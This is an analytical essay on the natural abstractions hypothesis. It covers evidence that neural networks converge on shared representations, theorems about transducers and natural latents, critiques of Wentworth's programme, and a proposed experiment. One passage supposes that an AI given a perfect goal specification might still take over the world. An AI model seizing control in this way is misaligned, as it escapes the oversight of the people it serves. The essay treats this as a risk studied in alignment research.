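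*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after they committed to an answer. Their similarity on CKA, the global measure, fell from 0.875 before the decision to 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models converge in how they encode a question and much less in what they compute from it. But two models with the same concepts could still have different representations after the decision if they chose different answers. The paper also found that untrained networks with random weights had higher CKA scores than trained ones, so the 0.875 isn't good evidence that the models learned anything in common.

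### Rival explanations of the similarity

Today's networks describe the same world, but they also have similar architectures, training data and training objectives, and they may all be biased toward simple solutions.

Shared data is the most obvious rival explanation for similar representations. Most photographs and text on the internet come from people, who record what interests them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators with two quite different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. Both had learned the same distribution of images, which apparently mattered more than their architecture.

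It is hard to tell whether networks form similar representations because they share data or because the world has structure, since photographs of trees resemble one another partly because trees do. One way to separate these explanations is to change who selects the data. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* mentions a 2018 finding that rotation alone can align the space of word representations for one language with the space for another. The two sets of texts were different, so the networks can't have matched by learning the same sentences. But speakers of every language write about food, money and family, so the match might still reflect what people care about.

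Architecture also explains some of the similarity. Of the four language models compared, three read text from left to right, and the fourth, the FLAN-T5 encoder, reads a whole passage at once. On CKA, the three were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted similarity better than the training organisation or data source did. However, nearest-neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups. Architecture therefore seems to explain high global scores better than it explains the agreement about neighbours, which is the more reliable finding.

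A shared objective is unlikely to explain all of the similarity, because Simon and colleagues cite similar representations in networks trained on labelled pictures and networks trained without labels. But objectives and architectures tend to go together. The models that read from left to right also learn by predicting the next word, so comparing them with FLAN-T5 doesn't show whether the objective or the architecture matters.

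The remaining rival explanation for similar representations is a bias towards simple solutions. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that all systems may converge on the easiest features, whether or not these matter most to what the systems compute. For example, if every vision network easily tells indoor scenes from outdoor ones, that split could dominate the similarity scores, while the features that distinguish breeds of dog hardly affect them. More hopefully, the paper also suggests that only some solutions may be efficient enough to compute or learn, and that convergence may reflect these real limits.

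Without assuming anything about the concepts in the data, researchers can prove that representations converge in some simplified networks. Simon and colleagues give the example of very wide networks with random features. The similarity between two inputs is an average over many features, so it is nearly the same in each network, just as two long runs of die rolls have nearly the same average. In networks whose layers are all linear, the training algorithm itself tends to produce similar representations. Simon and colleagues still think that the similarity between more varied networks may ultimately come from structure that the data share, such as the way a few words account for much of the text in any language.

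### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these rivals. It says that

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | rival).

Suppose someone thinks two explanations for similar representations are equally likely. One is that the structure of the world makes minds converge, and the other is that networks are alike only because they learn from the same human-made data. The probabilities in this example are invented.

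Suppose two new models trained on internet data turn out to have similar representations, and the probability of this is 0.9 if the world makes minds converge and 0.7 if only shared data does. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. The increase is small because the similarity is almost as likely under the second explanation.

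Suppose two networks trained on very different sources, such as sonar recordings and a physics simulation, turn out to have the same concepts of objects. If this result has a probability of 0.8 when the world makes minds converge and 0.1 when only shared data does, it raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the networks did not share those concepts, the probability would fall from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. The experiment could therefore be strong evidence for or against the hypothesis.

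Repeating the weak experiment wouldn't make up the difference. Ten independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.7 would raise the probability from 50% to about 92%, but ten pairs of models trained on the internet are not independent. If shared data made the first pair similar, it will almost certainly make the next nine similar too, so each new pair adds little evidence.

### Whether similar behaviour forces similar structure

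Another approach is to prove that any mind with a certain behaviour must have a certain internal structure. Such a proof would also apply to minds that nobody has built yet. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, tries to do this for transducers, which are machines with hidden states that take inputs and produce outputs with some probability. A transducer can model the world, with an agent's actions as inputs and its observations as outputs. Cifuentes asks whether two transducers that behave almost identically must have matching states.

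In general they need not. For example, a box might have two buttons and a display. The first press always shows a blank symbol, and every later press shows the same digit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever buttons are pressed. The box could flip one coin during the first press and display the result from then on. It could also flip two coins during the first press and let the button used for the second press determine which result it displays from then on.

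Nobody could tell these boxes apart from the outside, but if the two coins land 0 and 1, the second box is in a state where the left button would show 0 and the right button would show 1. The first box has no such state. Cifuentes proves that no single transducer can be a simplified version of every mechanism with this behaviour, even if each is allowed almost half the largest possible error at every step.

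Natural latents still apply in this example. Any two displays after the first press each reveal the digit and are independent given the digit, so the digit is an exact natural latent over them. By the translation theorem, any mediator in either box therefore determines the digit. The boxes differ only in when the digit is decided, so the theorem can guarantee a shared concept even when the surrounding mechanisms do not match.

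Cifuentes gets positive results by restricting the kind of transducer. A linear transducer represents its state as a vector and updates it by matrix multiplication, and its internal "probabilities" may be negative. The smallest number of dimensions this vector can have is the rank of a table with a row for every history and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of seeing that history followed by that continuation. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others.

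If two processes assign nearly the same probabilities, their tables are nearly the same. Cifuentes proves that when the rank is finite, the smallest linear transducer for any sufficiently similar process maps onto the smallest one for the original process, with an error of at most 2Γε. Here ε is the difference in behaviour and Γ is a constant that depends on the original process.

The guarantee is much weaker when the hidden states are hard to tell apart, because Γ is larger. Suppose someone draws one of the two biased coins from the bag described earlier and keeps flipping it, which is a process of rank 2. If one model gives each coin a 50% chance of being drawn and another gives them 51% and 49%, then ε is 0.01. If the coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time, one can choose Γ to be about 9.4, so the error is at most 0.19, on a scale where the starting state has size 1. If they land heads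 60% and 40% of the time, the same calculation gives a Γ of about 150.

Cifuentes also considers predictive transducers, whose states contain no more information about the future than the history does. The smallest one for any process puts two histories in the same state exactly when they lead to the same predictions. Small differences in behaviour can change these states greatly. Suppose two models predict fair coin flips, except that if the first twenty flips all land heads, one predicts heads forever and the other predicts tails forever. They differ only in a case with a probability of about one in a million, yet the state that predicts tails forever has no close counterpart in the other model. Two models are guaranteed to have matching states only if their predictions are close after every possible history, however unlikely.

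Cifuentes presents these results as theoretical support for convergence, assuming that networks contain these kinds of transducers. Earlier experiments found something like predictive transducers inside language-model architectures, but nobody has yet found linear ones.

The most serious objection is that a network need not use the smallest representation. The linear theorem compares only the smallest transducers, and Cifuentes found no single error bound that also covers larger ones under the same measure of distance. Real networks have billions of spare parameters, and ordinary training does not require them to remove unused structure. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a different class of models, that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to the data and still have dissimilar representations. It also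 suggests that the biases of larger models may favour similarity, in which case good predictions alone don't explain the similarity.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that training creates some pressure towards small representations, for example when a network has to pass information through a narrow layer. This is plausible, but it needs its own evidence, because a theorem about behaviour doesn't establish it.

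### Minds with other data and other senses

Brains offer a comparison with a different kind of mind. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that networks with very different architectures and training all predict brain recordings about equally well. Some researchers conclude that every system converges on the same representations, but the networks perform equally well particularly when the comparison has many adjustable parameters, so the method may be too flexible to tell good models of the brain from bad ones. Simon and colleagues describe the extent of the match between networks and brains as controversial. Even a perfect match would cover only animals that see the same kinds of objects as the people who took the photographs.

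One critic of the convergence hypotheses accepts that today's networks are converging, but argues that it doesn't follow that every capable AI system will arrive at the same model of reality, or that alignment will be easier as a result. The argument has three main parts:

- Even the temperature of a gas depends on human choices. To define the entropy of a gas, a physicist has to divide its continuous range of states into cells, and nothing in the physics fixes the size of the cells.
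- Physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and the limits that connect them are often abrupt. There may be no single description for every mind to converge on.
- All the data come through human instruments and human interests. Cameras record the light that people can see, and people choose where to point them.

On this view, current networks form similar representations because they all learn about the human-scale world. A network trained only on quantum simulations, or on the movements of galaxies, might develop concepts that people couldn't translate. If so, alignment researchers could rely on shared concepts only while developers keep training on human data.

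The critic's point about temperature is the weakest. Changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. The critic also objects that temperature has no single physical basis, because a gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature. But the definition of a natural latent doesn't require the parts to be made of the same thing. Either the walls of a hot oven or the radiation inside it is enough to determine the oven's temperature.

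The patchwork argument is also weaker than it seems. The Universality Hypothesis allows for many natural abstractions that people have never needed, so a network with unfamiliar concepts of galaxies would not refute it. It would count against the hypothesis if a system that had to deal with people and cars did so successfully without anything like the concepts of a person and a car. An AI that acts among people has to predict things at the human scale, whatever else it learned from.

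The argument about data is much harder to answer. Almost all of the evidence for convergence comes from networks trained on data that people made or selected, so it can't show what other networks would do. The critic accepts that networks trained this way will probably keep using concepts that people can understand. Their doing so might be enough for much of alignment in the near term, but it would depend on developers choosing such data, not on a fact about the world.

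### Whether the shared features are natural latents

None of the similarity studies measured mediation or redundancy, so they provide almost no evidence for the Redundant Information Hypothesis.

Similarity scores are also a poor substitute for those measurements. Natural latents over the same observables are relabellings of one another, and a relabelling can completely change which items are close together. Suppose one network stores a temperature as a single number and another stores its three digits in separate neurons. In the first, 19.9 is very close to 20.0 and far from 29.9. In the second, 19.9 is the point (1, 9, 9), which is close to 29.9 at (2, 9, 9) and far from 20.0 at (2, 0, 0). Both networks encode the temperature exactly, so a low score doesn't show that two networks lack a common natural latent. When two networks do place the same items close together, something other than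 a common latent must explain it, such as a preference for smooth encodings.

A high score doesn't show that the shared features are natural latents either. Many old photographs have a date stamped in one corner. No other part of the photograph reveals the date, so it is not redundant over the photograph's parts. Networks trained to read the date would still all learn to represent it, because their task requires it.

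### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could separate these explanations by building an artificial world with known hidden features, training networks on it, and checking which features the networks come to share. Because the researcher sets the probabilities, they can calculate both errors exactly instead of estimating them, as they would have to for real images.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a small version of such a world. It has two planted concepts, shape and colour, each with two values. They asked whether a network represents the difference between a square and a circle in the same direction for red objects as for blue ones. They measured this with the cosine similarity α between the two directions. For a simple linear network, they proved that training ends with

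α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)).

Here νx measures how strongly the inputs mix shape with colour, relative to how strongly they show shape alone, and νy is the same ratio for the required outputs. With νx at 0.5, α is 0.33 when νy is also 0.5 and 0.82 when νy is 0.02. So two networks that see the same pictures can represent shape quite differently if they have different tasks. The activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) also matters. With the common ReLU function, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs.

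Yang and colleagues planted concepts but didn't vary their redundancy. Cifuentes proposes a related experiment, training networks on data from known linear transducers and then looking for those transducers inside the networks. A test of natural latents could combine the two ideas.

1. Each example has two halves, X1 and X2, made of many small patches. Some hidden bits have noisy copies in both halves, and others appear in a single patch. The researcher sets the redundancy error of each repeated bit by choosing how many copies each half contains. The hidden bits together mediate exactly if the remaining noise is independent.
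2. The training objective gives extra weight to the patches that contain single bits, so that a network gains as much from learning a single bit as from learning a repeated one. Otherwise, the networks might share the repeated bits only because these were more useful.
3. Some bits of each kind are easy to detect, such as a bright colour, and others are hard, such as a faint pattern.
4. A second version of the world has the same hidden bits but displays them with different symbols. A third version swaps which bits are repeated.
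5. Networks with several architectures and objectives train on each version, and untrained networks serve as a control. A probe then tests whether each network represents each bit.

The explanations predict different results:

| If similarity comes from | Networks should share |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | the bits with low redundancy error, in every version and architecture, including after the swap |
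| Shared data | many bits when they trained on the same version, and far fewer when they did not |
| Architecture or objective | different bits in different designs, whatever the data |
| A bias towards simplicity | the easy bits, whether or not they are repeated |
| Usefulness for the task | repeated and single bits equally often |

The result in the final row would support the Universality Hypothesis and count against the Redundant Information Hypothesis, because the networks would have converged on features whose information is not found in more than one part of the world.

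If a network is trained only to predict X2 from X1, a bit that appears in only one half is useless to it. The network will drop that bit, so the objective itself will make it favour repeated bits. At least one objective should therefore require the network to reconstruct the whole example. Wentworth and Lorell also expect systems to favour natural latents when individual inputs are unreliable. The researcher could test this by hiding random patches during training and checking whether the networks then favour the repeated bits more strongly.

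## Whether the programme's scope is too broad

An experiment on an artificial world would test the hypothesis for a few networks and a few planted features. The hypothesis is meant to hold for most minds and most everyday concepts, and its supporters hope to use it for several quite different purposes. Critics have objected to its breadth in all three respects.

### Which minds

The phrase "most cognitive systems" has no agreed meaning. On AXRP, Wentworth discussed agency in things as different as E. coli and financial markets. One reader of the 2023 critique complained that whenever two systems failed to share a concept, a defender could reply that the hypothesis covers only "most" systems.

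*Abstractions are not Natural*, a November 2024 essay, turns this complaint into an argument. The writer describes four ways in which systems can differ and so fail to share concepts:

- Senses: a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue.
- Surroundings: someone who has never left a remote island will have no concept of a laptop.
- Physical limits: a tarantula will not form the concept of Bulgaria, however many lectures on Bulgarian history it attends.
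- Goals: honeybees track the dance that shows where the nectar is, and people mostly have no reason to.

If defenders dismiss each case of disagreement by saying they never expected agreement there, the hypothesis may end up covering only systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. It would then be close to the claim that identical systems think alike.

The essay's most careful example isolates the effect of a system's goals on the concepts it learns. Two systems play a game on a 6-by-6 grid that starts as a random pattern of black and white squares. Each can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square under it. System A scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B scores for white squares on the outer rim and black ones in the inner 4-by-4 block. Both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction for every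 square. The writer expects A to learn the concept "top half" and B to learn "outer rim".

This counterexample is weaker than it looks. If the starting squares are independent, the only natural latent over them is a constant, so the theory does not predict that either system will learn any particular concept. The game still shows that goals alone can make a concept useful. The hypothesis therefore holds only if everyday concepts are unlike "outer rim" in this game.

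One commenter pointed out that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. A small calculation supports this. Suppose someone sees a finished board without knowing whether A or B played it. The two winning patterns differ on 18 of the 36 squares, some on the left and some on the right. Either side therefore reveals the player, and the two sides are independent once the player is known. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent, although nothing like it existed before anyone played.

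### What would count against the hypothesis

The commenter who replied to the essay in most detail accepted only one of the four restrictions, that the systems must have mostly the same surroundings. They argued that a system with different senses needs more ability before it converges. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they acquired both concepts as their technology improved. Another commenter noted that some deaf-blind people learn to follow speech by feeling the speaker's face.

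The reply said that differences in goals and limits shouldn't prevent convergence either, and that a failure to converge across them would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. It applied this only to systems whose goals reward fairly general abilities and that actually acquire those abilities, which excludes tarantulas, for example. Narrower systems should still draw their concepts from the same discrete set, but they will use fewer of them.

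According to the reply, an agent that cared only about the exact positions of particular atoms could in principle simulate everything in full detail, but this would take exponentially more computation or data. It could also use a bad abstraction and make wrong predictions. On this argument, an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly without that extra computation or data.

Other defenders described the hypothesis differently. One said that it is mostly about how information is distributed in the environment, but that it would still count as evidence against the hypothesis if AI systems failed to converge. Another said that shared surroundings explain more of people's agreement than their internal similarities do, which is a matter of degree. These differences confused the essay's writer. Whenever the writer mentioned systems that don't share abstractions, people agreed that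 this was obvious and moved on to another part of the hypothesis. The writer suggested dropping the name and discussing what each person believes about the world.

The complaint is fair, but the result described in the first reply would refute the hypothesis. To test for that result, researchers would have to measure a system's general ability without looking at its concepts. Otherwise they could always say that a system without human-like concepts wasn't general enough. They could fix a wide range of tasks and a computing budget in advance, then examine the concepts of every system that passes.

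The claim about narrower systems is easier to test now. Researchers could train many small networks, changing the goal slightly from one to the next. If natural abstractions form a discrete set, the networks' concepts should stay the same over a range of goals and then jump. Concepts that change smoothly with the goal would count against discreteness.

### Differences between languages and cultures

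People have nearly identical brains and senses, so differences between their concepts are a problem for the hypothesis. John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 plan, objected that abstractions differ between languages, cultures and academic fields. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. He suggested that an AI might likewise invent concepts that are as natural as zero but that people don't yet have.

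He proposed separating two hypotheses, and *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a survey of the evidence, adopted the distinction. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that humans and AI systems will converge on one definitive natural abstraction. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that the set of natural abstractions is small enough that an AI that learns many of them will probably find the ones people use. Cultural differences are much stronger evidence against the unique version than against the useful one.

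Wentworth answers that cultures choose different concepts from the same discrete set. People on an island near the equator may never need the concept of snow, while people elsewhere may distinguish many kinds. Each of those kinds is still an unambiguous concept. He compares this to finding clusters in data. If points form six clumps, arranged in two rows of three, one method might find the six clumps, another the two rows and another the three columns, but no sensible method would find a continuous range of answers between these.

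A discrete set of groupings can still be large, however. There are 203 ways to sort six clumps into groups, and 115,975 ways to sort ten. The layout of the clumps makes most of these groupings unreasonable, but the argument depends on a restriction like this to keep the set small.

Colour is a harder case because the spectrum of light has no gaps. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, while English calls both "blue". A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre isn't, since other cultures have used yards and cubits. Similarly, hue might be natural even if the boundaries between colour words are not. This defence is reasonable, but it means that many ordinary words don't name natural abstractions.

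Legal concepts raise a related problem. American law once held that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height, but this changed after the invention of the aeroplane. One reader took this as evidence that people's concepts depend on their goals and tools. Wentworth replied that the concept had stayed the same and people had corrected a bad definition of it. That is plausible for concepts like "tree", but less so for ownership. Before aeroplanes, nothing about how people used their land determined how high their ownership extended, so lawmakers had to weigh the interests of landowners and travellers.

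### Which concepts

The theory handles the temperature of a gas well, but it has more difficulty with "dog". A single atom is hardly ever enough to tell a dog from a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. Larger pieces are more informative, and any piece containing DNA is enough. But one reader pointed out that a precisely engineered nanomachine might have no small part that reveals what the whole machine is doing.

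One of the programme's developers agreed that this was an open problem and suggested a looser condition. A person can probably recognise a dog from a random 2% of its atoms, so perhaps any latent that can be recovered this way also makes the atoms nearly independent in some suitable sense. The known counterexamples spread information so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it but any smaller set reveals nothing. The developer thought these counterexamples needed pieces that hold enormous amounts of information, so limiting the size of each piece might exclude them.

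That limit would have to be very strict, because the pieces of a shared secret can be small. Adi Shamir's 1979 method for sharing secrets can split a secret into 10,000 pieces of 14 bits each, so that any 200 reveal it and any 199 reveal nothing. Anyone who knows the secret and 199 pieces can work out all the others, so the pieces are very far from independent given the secret. Dogs don't work this way, but the looser condition needs some other assumption to exclude things that do.

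Numbers are a problem for a different reason. A commenter on the 2024 essay offered the counting numbers as an obvious proof that natural abstractions exist, although you can't tell from any single cup on a table that there are three. The programme can partly deal with this, because the number of balls in a closed box stays the same and can be counted at any time, so it can be part of a natural latent over time. This doesn't explain why people use the same number for three balls, three days and three mistakes.

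Human values are the most important case for alignment. A reader of the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth's annual statement of his research plans, argued that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less natural for AI systems, because they depend on the kind of mind that has them. The reader added that how people's values would change with more reflection also depends on how human minds work. Another objection is that "good" may be a natural abstraction, but so may "seems good but is actually bad". Researchers who found natural latents in a network would still not know whether they had found the first, the second or a mixture.

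In 2021, Wentworth answered a similar objection by arguing that an agent's values affect which natural abstractions it uses, but not which ones exist. If human concepts come from a discrete set that doesn't depend on values, researchers could specify what people care about without a detailed model of human values.

He and Lorell make a related argument about laws. People invent laws and can change them, but many citizens, police officers and courts follow the same ones. An alien could learn the laws from any large enough group of these people, and couldn't change them by looking at the data differently. The same argument applies to love and humour, since an AI that deals with people has to predict what they care about and laugh at. So a capable AI would probably have a concept of human love, without necessarily caring about love itself.

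### Which uses

In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell aim to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look among those concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's own search process towards it. The *Natural Abstractions* page of the Shallow Review describes the research as aimed at the worst case, so a rough similarity between a person's concept and an AI's would not be enough.

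Wentworth accepts that shared concepts would not make AI safe. In 2021 he wrote that a powerful AI given a perfect specification of "a strawberry on a plate" would produce exactly that, but might still take over the world in the process. He also gave roughly a 10% chance of success to rewarding networks for good behaviour and fixing problems as they arise, even though he expected the natural abstraction part of the argument to hold.

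Redirecting an AI's search also assumes that the AI has a search process whose goal someone can replace. One critic asked how a neurosurgeon would edit a person so that proving a particular mathematical conjecture became their only aim in life. Human values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships, and the critic expects the first very capable AI systems to be similar.

Wentworth works on abstraction despite all this because many different alignment plans get stuck on it. This justifies a broad research topic, but it doesn't show that one theory can cover everything. The same critic compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for useful technologies, which probably depend on thousands of separate ideas.

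### Soares's review

In March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. He had worked on similar ideas and wanted the programme to succeed. He hoped that concepts like "window" might be messier versions of the energy of a gas, which even a superintelligence would need for long-range predictions unless it knew the starting state almost perfectly. But he thought Wentworth claimed much more than his mathematics supported.

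One of Soares's complaints concerned Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Wentworth had argued that a group can sensibly refuse a guaranteed gain. Suppose an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses, although accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 richer. Soares replied that capable reasoners would accept both deals, if necessary by agreeing in advance to share the gains. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

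The most serious complaint was about Wentworth's claim that distant variables are independent given whatever information survives resampling. Soares found that the theorem holds only for infinitely many variables and doesn't hold even approximately for a large finite number. Since there are only finitely many windows in the world, the theorem couldn't explain the concept of a window.

The gap can be large. Suppose many records copy the same hidden bit, and each is wrong 1% of the time. With infinitely many records, resampling never erases the bit, and the records are independent given it. With any finite number, resampling eventually erases the bit, so only a constant survives. Two records share 0.86 bits given a constant, so the unexplained information is 0.86 bits for a million or a trillion records but zero for infinitely many.

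Natural latents avoid this problem, because the hidden bit is already a good approximate natural latent over just two of these records.

Soares's other technical complaint was that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes a small summary exists, although the question was why such summaries exist. A small unknown quantity doesn't guarantee a small summary. For example, suppose the errors in measurements of a length follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces far more extreme values. The unknown length is a single number, but no summary much shorter than the full list of measurements keeps all the information they give about it. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

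After the review appeared, Wentworth wrote that the conversations had taken place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had also underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems. He doubted that this fully explained why he and Soares saw the work so differently.

Soares still liked Wentworth's intuitions and was glad he was pursuing them. But he guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used. If so, the programme could succeed mathematically and researchers could still know little about what an AI would learn.

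### Formality and attention

The critique that Chan, Lang and Jenner had published twelve days earlier also found fault with the informal proofs. Wentworth replied that one should add formality only when it is the right formality. He had known that the theory would eventually have to handle finite systems but had not known how, so he wrote proof sketches at a level of detail he expected to survive the change. He thought academic researchers often add unhelpful formal detail because it makes their work easier to defend. The critics agreed that formalising the wrong setting doesn't help much, but thought more precision would get him to useful results sooner.

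Later events partly support Wentworth. The critics' full proof of the telephone theorem concerned an infinite limit that natural latents no longer need. But careful proofs also catch mistakes, whether or not the framework is final. Wentworth relied on the locality claim for some time before he found its proof was wrong. The 2025 resampling proof also turned out to be wrong after two outside researchers checked it.

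One of the critique's authors later explained that they had written it because many junior researchers were excited about natural abstractions and some were too optimistic about the progress so far. Looking back, the author thought this mattered less because interest in the topic seemed to have declined. Excitement had grown around newer areas, including tests of dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth had also stopped mentoring at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, so fewer of them encountered his ideas. Many people might also have quietly become more pessimistic.

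The author wondered whether the impression of a decline was wrong. Even if it was right, only growing pessimism would be relevant to whether the hypothesis is true, though fewer researchers would mean fewer people to run experiments or check proofs.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by how it changes over time. Scientists protect a programme's central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them, and Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the adjustments predict something new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune near the predicted position. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and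 some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if its revisions only explain away its problems.

The natural abstractions programme has kept its central claim, that the world favours certain summaries, while changing the mathematics several times.

| Revision | Problem it addressed | New claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone theorem, 2021 | Computing distant information directly is infeasible | Information that travels far is conserved from one layer to the next | True in the limit |
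| Resampling, 2022 | The summary depended on how one drew the layers | The remaining details follow an exponential family | The proof failed, and Wentworth now thinks the claim is probably false |
| Lightcone theorem, 2023 | Earlier results needed infinite limits | Distant variables are independent given the starting state | True, but the starting state is as large as the system |
| Natural latents, from late 2023 | Earlier results handled approximation badly | A natural latent translates into any other model that predicts the same observables | True, with an error bound in bits |

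The move to natural latents repaired a fault and also added a theorem about translating between two people's models. The earlier versions described what information survives over a distance but had no such theorem. The new theorem also makes a testable prediction about which concepts a network's internal state must determine.

By Lakatos's standard this is only half of what a progressive programme needs, because he also required observations to confirm some of its new predictions. The programme has published no such result for natural latents. Besides the two experiments that Wentworth had not written up, he ran simple checks in 2022 on networks trained to read handwritten digits, but these tested the older idea of information at a distance.

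The claims about minds are less progressive. They first covered "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", then systems shaped by local selection pressures, and defenders now add that the systems must have general abilities. Each change makes it easier to exclude awkward cases. The general-ability condition does imply that systems with different goals should become more alike as they improve. Recent vision and language models do agree more about which items are similar as they get better, but their shared training data could also explain this. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the discovery of Neptune was for Newton's theory, because nobody had another reason to expect a planet there.

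At the end of 2025, *The Plan* called natural latents a major foothold and reported that the main focus had moved to finding the next one. Wentworth listed open questions, such as why so many technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by wires, and how to find the laws that connect high-level quantities. He also proposed training networks with different architectures on data from real physical systems and checking whether their representations converge. These are sensible questions, but they haven't yet led to predictions. Lakatos set no deadline for success, and he thought a programme could recover after a long period without it.

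### Narrower claims that could survive alone

The safest claim is the translation theorem, which covers two models that agree about some observables and divide them in the same way. A programme that claimed only this would have to give up general claims about which minds share concepts, how often natural latents exist and whether anyone can compute the translation.

Another option, which *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests, is to claim that the world has objectively good summaries without claiming that most minds will use them. General relativity might be the right way to think about gravity, but an agent might not care about gravity, or might need only Newton's theory. This version keeps much of the mathematics but drops the claim that minds converge. To restore that claim, someone would have to prove that any agent that achieves its goals must use these summaries.

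Under Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis, an AI would still learn many natural abstractions, including most of ours, but there might be several similar ones for each human concept. A few labelled examples would then not be enough to identify which one a person meant. Maxwell therefore thought the most promising part of Wentworth's plan was a method for checking whether a system had learned a particular abstraction.

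Alex Altair, whose conversation with the essay's writer helped prompt it, suggested a version that allows for degrees, in which small changes to an agent's goals would change its concepts only slightly, and very different concepts would require exponentially different goals. This would replace the vague word "most" with a measurable relationship. It requires ways to measure the difference between two goals and between two sets of concepts, and the essay's writer knew of no work that had attempted this.

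The version of the hypothesis closest to the existing evidence is that capable networks trained on human data come to represent many things in similar ways. It no longer covers minds that learn from other sources, and it leaves open whether the shared features are natural latents.
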